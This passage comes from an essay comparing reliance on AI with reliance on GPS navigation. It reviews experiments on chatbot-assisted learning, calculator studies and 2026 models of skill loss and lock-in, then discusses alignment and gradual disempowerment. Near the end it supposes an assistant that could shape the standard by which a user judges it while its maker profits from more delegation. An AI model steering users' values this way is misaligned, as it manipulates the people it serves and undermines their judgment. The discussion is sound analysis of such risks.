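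Adults don't lose the ability to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems themselves and seen the correct answers after their mistakes, so they were better practised. The skipping suggests that the AI users also made less effort, but they were paid the same whatever they did, and skipping let them finish sooner. Someone who needed the answer for their own purposes might have persisted longer.

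How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as those who never had AI. The few who had AI but chose not to use it solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than those who never had it, although both groups had practised without help. Those who declined help were evidently more able or more determined than average, even though the groups had scored similarly at the start. Lower ability or determination may likewise explain part of the poor results of those who asked for answers.

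Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see AI finish a task in seconds come to expect every task to be that quick. Working alone then feels harder, so they are more likely to ask AI next time. Anxious navigators may be caught in a similar loop, but the experiments were too short to show whether one develops with AI use.

### Feedback that changed what people asked for

Maier and colleagues tested whether people could keep full access to AI and still learn. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 704 British adults to five groups and asked them to practise ten fraction problems, then solve six without help. One group had no AI, and the other four had a chatbot that normally gave only guidance but supplied a full answer if explicitly asked.

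Two of the chatbot groups received feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the chatbot, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but it didn't tell them how much help to ask for next time. Their odds of requesting a full answer were about half those of people without feedback (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00), and their odds of solving a final problem were about 50 per cent higher (1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33).

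The researchers registered these predictions in advance and tested only in the predicted direction. Both results would have fallen just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test, so another team should repeat the experiment. Feedback only raised scores to about the level of people who had practised without AI, who solved 65 per cent of the final problems. People with feedback solved 67 per cent, or 64 per cent if they were also in the reward scheme described below.

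Feedback made people less likely to ask for another answer, though it didn't stop them from asking for a first. After requesting one full answer, people with feedback requested another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without it. The feedback did not make people better at predicting their own scores, so it seems to have changed their habits without giving them a more accurate idea of their ability.

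Maier and colleagues also tried rewarding people with points, which had no cash value. Two groups earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only one point if they had asked for the full answer. People in these groups asked for less help of any kind, but did no better on the final problems. Someone who stops asking for hints as well as answers may protect her score without learning more.

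Access to the chatbot did little harm in this experiment, even without feedback. People who had it solved 62 per cent of the final problems and people without AI solved 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues think this is because people had to ask explicitly for an answer, and fewer than 40 per cent ever did. Participants also had a reason to keep practising, because Maier and colleagues had told them in advance that the last test would measure what they could do alone, whereas Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning.

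### Calculators

Teachers and parents worried about pocket calculators for much the same reasons people now worry about AI. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, one that pooled 79 classroom studies (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) and another that pooled 54 (Ellington, 2003), and report that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This is the strongest evidence that a powerful aid need not weaken the skill it replaces.

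Those reviews support a narrower conclusion than the summary suggests. Ellington found the clearest gains when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed but showed no harm. Hembree and Dessart found one exception, in the fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Most children in these studies had a teacher who decided when they used calculators and still taught them arithmetic by hand. Few adults have that kind of guidance when they use AI or GPS.

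A calculator also leaves more to its user, who has to work out which numbers to enter and what to do with the result. Margondai and colleagues argue that generative AI may break the pattern because it composes the answer as well as calculating, but they call this a hypothesis. Bastani's results fit it, since the students whose chatbot offered only hints had to work out the solutions themselves, like children with a calculator, and they lost little or nothing.

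Margondai and colleagues also cite a review by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is evidence against the idea that technology in general damages ageing minds, but people whose thinking is already failing may give up computers and phones, just as older people who drive little have less use for GPS. The review also concerns general cognitive health, and someone can stay mentally sharp while losing a particular skill.

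### Minutes, months and three years

Most experiments with chatbots are too short to detect the slow loss that people worry about with GPS. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after a session of about 15 minutes, and Maier and colleagues also did everything in one session. The study in which students gained from AI tested them again after a week.

In one of the longest chatbot experiments, which ran for four months, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 adults write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. The chatbot users remembered less of what they had just written, and their brain activity showed weaker connections between regions. But each person wrote for only 20 minutes in each of three sessions, and only 18 came back for a fourth, in which they switched conditions. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *A minimal dynamical model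 of human-AI cognitive coevolution* and conclude that early studies of AI do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using it.

None of the chatbot studies described here followed people for as long as the three years between the two tests of Dahmani and Bohbot's 13 drivers, but studies of other kinds of AI have lasted that long. The Norwegian trial ran from late 2021 to mid-2025, although each doctor took part for only some of that time. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors who used detection software did not become worse at finding adenomas without it. They caution that doctors' skills can change over three years for other reasons, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

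AI companies hold records of how millions of people use their products. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that these records show what people asked for and received, but not whether they could have done the task alone. Similarly, surveys of how often people use GPS don't measure whether they could find their way without it.

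## What does the navigation case predict for AI, and where does the comparison fail?

If people come to rely on AI as they came to rely on satellite navigation, four predictions follow, though the evidence from navigation supports some much better than others.

| Prediction | How to test it with AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Use spreads from hard tasks to routine ones | Record for several years which tasks the same people hand over, and how well they could do each one alone at the start | People go on handing over only tasks they do badly or rarely |
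| Results with the tool hold up while unaided skill falls | Test the same people every few months, with AI and without it | Unaided scores hold up, or both sets of scores fall |
| Users do not notice the fall | Ask people to predict their unaided score, then test them | Their predictions fall as their scores do |
| Leaving is harder than joining | Make AI cheaper or better for a limited time, then restore the old terms | Use drops back to its old level soon after the terms do |

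### How the predictions stand in 2026

GPS guidance spread only partly from unfamiliar towns to everyday trips, because directions add little near home. AI can help more with familiar work. Someone who writes good letters still saves time if a chatbot drafts them, so people could delegate more of their routine tasks to AI than they did to GPS. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people with AI mainly asked it for answers to fraction problems, although people without AI solved most such problems.

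People might hand tasks over to AI in the opposite order from navigation. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) cites blind comparisons in which AI scored higher than people on closed, structured tasks and lower on open-ended ones. If the same is true at work, people may hand over the routine tasks first.

There is less data from workplaces. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites figures on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes code as programmers type. Programmers accepted 30 per cent of its suggestions at first and 34 per cent six months later, and less experienced programmers accepted more. Delegation was therefore growing, but it was greatest among people who presumably found the work hardest, and the prediction is that delegation begins with them. Acceptance may also have risen because the suggestions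 improved. The prediction concerns the share of a week's work that a person or firm hands over, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

Drivers using GPS usually arrive, but heavy users do slightly worse on tests without it. Navigation therefore fits the idea that good results with a tool can hide a loss of skill, provided the loss is small. Only some of the AI studies fit this idea. Bastani's students showed the pattern, but the Polish doctors' results fell even while they were using the software. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, cites an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions that distinguished delegating to the assistant from using it to learn. Delegating was fast and produced few errors, but was associated with the least understanding. This matches the prediction, although comparing two ways of working does not show that anyone's skill declined.

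The evidence is more consistent that people miss the change, as the walkers in Kyoto and Bastani's students did. In one study that Krakauer cites, though, people who used AI more reported less critical thinking, especially the youngest. They may have noticed a change in their own thinking, but a questionnaire can't show whether they were right.

Navigation provides almost no evidence on whether it is harder to stop using a tool than to start. Google's spoken guidance has been free since 2009, so nobody has seen what drivers would do if it stopped being free, and private drivers can switch it off whenever they like. The Norwegian doctors did give up their software, and they found about as many polyps as before they had it. The prediction that stopping is harder therefore rests on theory, and several researchers published mathematical models of it in 2026.

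### A workforce that copies whoever earns more

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes a population of workers who all do the same task, either alone or with AI. Someone who works alone earns what her skill is worth, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an expert earns 1. Regardless of skill, everyone who uses AI earns the same amount, which I will call the benefit of AI.

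In Lambiotte's illustration, skill rises towards 1 with practice and fades towards 0 with reliance on AI. People reconsider whether to rely on it about once a week, while their skills adapt over about five weeks. A beginner who practises reaches 0.63 after five weeks and 0.95 after fifteen, while an expert who relies on AI falls to 0.37 and then 0.05 over the same periods.

Each time a worker reconsiders whether to use AI, she looks at one colleague, chosen at random. If he has made the other choice, she copies him with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference between his earnings and hers. If the benefit of AI is 0.6, an AI user earns 0.6 and an expert earns 1, so an AI user who looks at an expert switches 66 per cent of the time, and an expert who looks at an AI user switches 34 per cent of the time. The worker goes by what her colleague earns now, without accounting for her own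 lost skill. If her skill has faded to 0.1 and she copies an expert who earns 1, she will earn 0.1.

If one AI user works among experts, she earns the benefit of AI and everyone else earns 1, so her way of working spreads only if that benefit is greater than 1. How fast skills fade doesn't matter here, because nobody has lost any yet.

Going back to working alone is harder. Suppose one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, works alone among people who have relied on AI until their skill is gone. She has no skill either, so she gains almost nothing at first, and she may give up at any weekly review. Anyone she persuades also starts with no skill. Working alone spreads only if each holdout persuades more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, exceeds the benefit of AI.

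A simplified calculation shows why that average is low. If earnings did not influence her choice, a holdout surrounded by AI users would have a 50% chance of switching back to AI at each weekly review. She would hold out for two weeks on average, but her skill takes about five weeks to adapt, so her average skill would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The least skilled holdouts give up soonest, which raises the average slightly, and the threshold is 0.32.

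Experts therefore adopt AI only if its benefit exceeds 1, and a reliant population returns to working alone only if the benefit falls below 0.32. Between those values, whichever way of working is already established will last. For example, at a benefit of 0.6, experts keep earning 1 and reliant workers keep earning 0.6.

In the model, any one of those reliant workers who practised steadily on her own would earn more than she would with AI after about five weeks, and would make up her lost earnings after about eleven. But the workers in the model never look that far ahead. They make the mistake described earlier as melioration, and their colleagues' example reinforces it. The lock-in would be much weaker among workers who could plan three months ahead and afford to earn less in the meantime.

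Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. He let people choose at random on 2 per cent of their reviews, since otherwise a population of experts would have no AI user to copy. This narrows the range of benefits at which both ways of working last, from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82. He started with few AI users and a benefit of 0.6, raised the benefit to 1.2 for some weeks, and then returned it to 0.6. He counted a population as reliant if more than half of it still used AI 400 weeks (nearly eight years) later. After a 15-week advantage, none of 20 simulated populations stayed reliant. After 16 weeks 30 per cent did, and after 17 weeks all of them did. Faster forgetting shortened the advantage needed to about 11 weeks, and slower forgetting lengthened it to 37.

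These numbers are not forecasts, because Lambiotte did not fit the model to any data. The threshold of 0.32 also holds for only one set of assumptions. It would be 0.49 if people relearned twice as fast, and the simplified calculation gives about 0.62 if they reconsidered every four weeks instead of every week. People who stick with a decision for longer have more time to recover their skill, which makes a return easier.

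The most important assumption is that reliance eventually destroys the whole skill, and quickly. In Lambiotte's illustration, people lose half of the skill in about three and a half weeks. Krakauer fitted a curve to a review of 53 studies of unpractised skills and found that half of the eventual loss took about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 for physical ones. Even those studies concern skills that people had stopped using altogether, whereas most GPS users still find their own way on some trips.

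The model also assumes that AI is equally useful to everyone. When Lambiotte let skilled people get more out of AI, the range in which both ways of working persist shrank, in one version from a width of 0.24 to 0.05. Finally, the model assumes that workers all see one another's earnings. Drivers seldom know how well their neighbours navigate, and gain little by copying them, so the model describes a workplace better than private driving.

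### Related models and their evidence

Other researchers have found similar tipping points, though the quantities they vary are different.

| Model | What rises or falls | Reliance takes over above | People return below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambiotte, without random choices | Benefit of AI, where an expert earns 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, everyone has average skill | Benefit of AI, where an expert earns 1 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
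| Frigerio and colleagues, each person has her own skill | Benefit of AI, where an expert earns 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Krakauer | Availability of the tool, from 0 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Park and colleagues | Ability of AI compared with human experts | About 0.85 | No practical return, because relearning is too slow |

Frigerio and colleagues, working independently of Lambiotte, also model a force that discourages adoption. AI-assisted stories, designs and ideas tend to resemble one another, so each is worth less as more people use AI. Similarly, navigation apps crowd roads when they give many drivers the same advice. Lock-in occurs only if the loss of skill pushes people towards AI more strongly than the falling value of similar work pushes them away.

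Their two rows in the table show the effect of following individuals. In the second, people keep a way of working for about as long as their skills take to change. Those who work alone then stay good at it, so they remain worth copying even when average skill has fallen, and the gap between the two thresholds narrows sharply. The drawback is that the population becomes divided. An average test score would not distinguish three of the simulations, because in each about 40 per cent of people used AI and average skill was about 0.60. In one, nearly everyone was close to that average, while in another most people were either experts or almost helpless without AI.

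Frigerio and colleagues also allow for a skill that never disappears entirely. With the strength of crowding used in the table, reliance then locks people in only if it destroys more than about 27 per cent of the skill when they change their habits often, or more than about 53 per cent when habits last as long as skills take to change. These percentages depend on invented units, but nothing measured in GPS users suggests losses that large, so on this model satellite navigation would probably not have locked anyone in.

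Krakauer is more pessimistic about GPS because of what he calls transparency, the fraction of a tool's working that a user can reconstruct in her head. A map is transparent because someone who studies it can learn the layout. A satnav hides the calculation that chooses the route. In his model, a sufficiently opaque tool destroys the skill of every regular user, even one who started as an expert. The test scores of the older British drivers count against this, but not decisively, because few of them used GPS constantly.

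Park and colleagues make the boldest claim and draw most on the navigation research. Their two equations link human skill to the share of work people delegate. People learn only from the work they still do, learn more slowly when they have little skill left, and delegate more as AI's ability exceeds theirs by a wider margin. In their simulations, average human skill stays above 0.80 while AI's ability is below 0.80, and falls to 0.16 when AI's ability reaches 0.90.

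The modellers based the speed of forgetting in navigation on the correlation of −0.68 between GPS hours and change in spatial memory among Dahmani and Bohbot's 13 drivers, which they read as a decline of about 30 per cent over three years. But that correlation doesn't show that the drivers declined on average, let alone by how much. Krakauer relies on the same 13 people for his account of GPS. The agreement between the models and the navigation evidence is therefore weak support for either.

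Park and colleagues measure AI's ability by comparing its scores on four professional and academic tests with those of human experts. GPT-4 was at 0.86 in March 2023, so according to their model AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The collapse they predict would take time, so its absence today doesn't refute the model. They also fitted their equations to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they took internet use as a proxy for delegation, and the data end in 2022, before most pupils could have used a chatbot. They call the threshold a hypothesis.

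### Where AI differs from a navigation app

In some respects the comparison understates the risks of AI. A driver finds out within the hour whether the directions worked, but someone who asks AI for a diagnosis, a legal argument or a piece of code may need the skill she is losing to tell whether the answer is right. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42 per cent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. GPS users faced this problem on the sea ice, but drivers seldom do.

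GPS also does only one job, so a driver who loses her wayfinding skill keeps her other skills and can spend the time she saves on something she does better. Park and colleagues tested this kind of shift by adding a second skill to their model. Moving effort to the second skill raised people's total ability slightly, but only while AI was good at the first skill and poor at the second. Once AI was good at both, people's ability in both skills declined.

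An AI assistant can also take over the decision about what to delegate, because it can propose a goal, whereas a satnav needs the user to enter a destination. Krakauer argues that if a person is unsure of her goal and the tool is better at working it out, the choice of goals passes to the tool. He adds that she can't take it back if the tool's model is too large for her to learn. This conclusion depends on his assumption that whichever of the two reaches the goal faster ends up choosing it. People often keep a decision for other reasons. For example, someone may plan her own holiday because she enjoys doing so, even if she does it badly.

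Navigation software kept doing the same job as it improved, whereas AI is improving quickly and taking on new jobs, so a skill that seems safe to concentrate on this year may not be next year. The models mostly hold AI's ability fixed. When Lambiotte let the benefit of AI rise steadily, adoption lagged behind and then jumped. Adoption also lagged when the benefit fell. An industry might therefore see little change for some time, then have only a short time to decide which skills to keep.

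Firms face competitive pressure to rely on AI that private drivers did not face with GPS. A driver who switches off guidance loses a few minutes, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that give AI more authority. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, before it has done so. The nearest parallel in navigation is the Knowledge, which few people would study if the London taxi licence did not require it.

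In other respects the comparison overstates the danger of AI. A chatbot can explain each step, set an exercise or give only a hint, whereas turn-by-turn guidance does not explain its route or answer questions about the layout of a town. Frigerio and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned from AI explanations that left the decision to them, while recommendations improved their immediate decisions without comparable learning. Krakauer argues that the same language model can build skill in someone who reconstructs and checks its answers, and erode it in someone who accepts them. Users of a navigation app have a similar but much narrower choice between the map and the spoken directions.

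The GPS evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much skill people will lose to AI. It is more useful as a warning that such losses may go largely unmeasured. Even though wayfinding is a single narrow skill, only a handful of studies in twenty years of GPS use tested the same people twice.

### Doing what the user asked

AI researchers often call a system aligned if it does what its user wants. A navigation app does this on nearly every trip, but a driver asking for a route doesn't mention what several thousand such trips will do to her skill or to the local supply of paper maps. A tool can therefore carry out every request and still lead to a result its users would reject, because the result depends on all the requests together.

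This argument shows only that we can't tell from the success of each trip whether drivers would endorse the result. It holds even if GPS has made no one worse off.

If a driver might want to know her own town, it would be better for the app to ask her once, when she isn't on a trip, whether she wants to learn the area, and then follow her answer. Milder measures, such as the feedback in Maier's experiment, also leave the choice with the user. Someone might argue that the app fails only because it interprets her wants too narrowly, and that a better assistant would sometimes stay silent so she could learn the way. But it would then be withholding directions she had asked for, based on a guess about her deeper wishes. The guess could be wrong, and even if it were right, she wouldn't welcome the silence when she was late.

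Asking the user once works less well for a tool that also advises on what to delegate. A driver decides for herself whether knowing her town matters, but if she asks an AI assistant which tasks are worth learning, its answer helps shape the standard by which she later judges the assistant. The assistant's maker may also earn more if she delegates more. The assistant could influence her standard while following her instructions exactly, so doing what the user asks can't be the only test.

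### Would people notice and change course?

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and serve it, and because they earn money from their own work.

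If AI did most of that work, firms would no longer need workers, who would lose much of their income and bargaining power. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. They think it could become irreversible and even lead to human extinction, without any AI system seizing power. They also think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, because the danger comes from the combined effect of all the replacements.

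Satellite navigation supports one step of this argument, that many sensible choices can add up to a change nobody decided on. It offers little support for the rest. Most drivers never earned a living or held political influence by finding their own way, so GPS could not take either from them. Taxi drivers are the exception, because their knowledge is no longer scarce when an app gives anyone the route. Drivers' habits also can't show whether a loss of economic power would spread to culture and government, because that depends on institutions.

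Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to notice and stop this, because the pressures on each system weaken the other systems that might correct it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unconvincing. He objects that the feedback in such scenarios only makes matters worse, as though society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people interpret new technologies, debate them and organise against them, and that their beliefs can change events even when wrong, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to.

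If Jedlička's objection is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the outcome could still be bad. He expects conflict, reversals and sometimes lock-in, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

People in Igloolik and at the US Naval Academy noticed a risk from GPS and acted on it. In both cases, a group was responsible for the overall result and could point to a danger. Private drivers had no such group and perhaps faced no such danger, so their inaction is weak evidence that people ignore serious losses. AI already attracts far more public argument than GPS ever did, which favours Jedlička's view.

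Noticing the loss may not be enough to reverse it, however. In Lambiotte's model, people could know exactly what they had lost and still get poor results from working alone for the first few weeks. Lambiotte suggests helping them through that period with training, which would raise the threshold at which a population can return. Park and colleagues simulated one day in five without AI and found that average skill settled at about 0.31 instead of 0.16, nearly twice as high but still less than a third of full skill. Both remedies would immediately require spending or reduce output, so firms in close competition would have reason to avoid them unless their rivals had to adopt them too.
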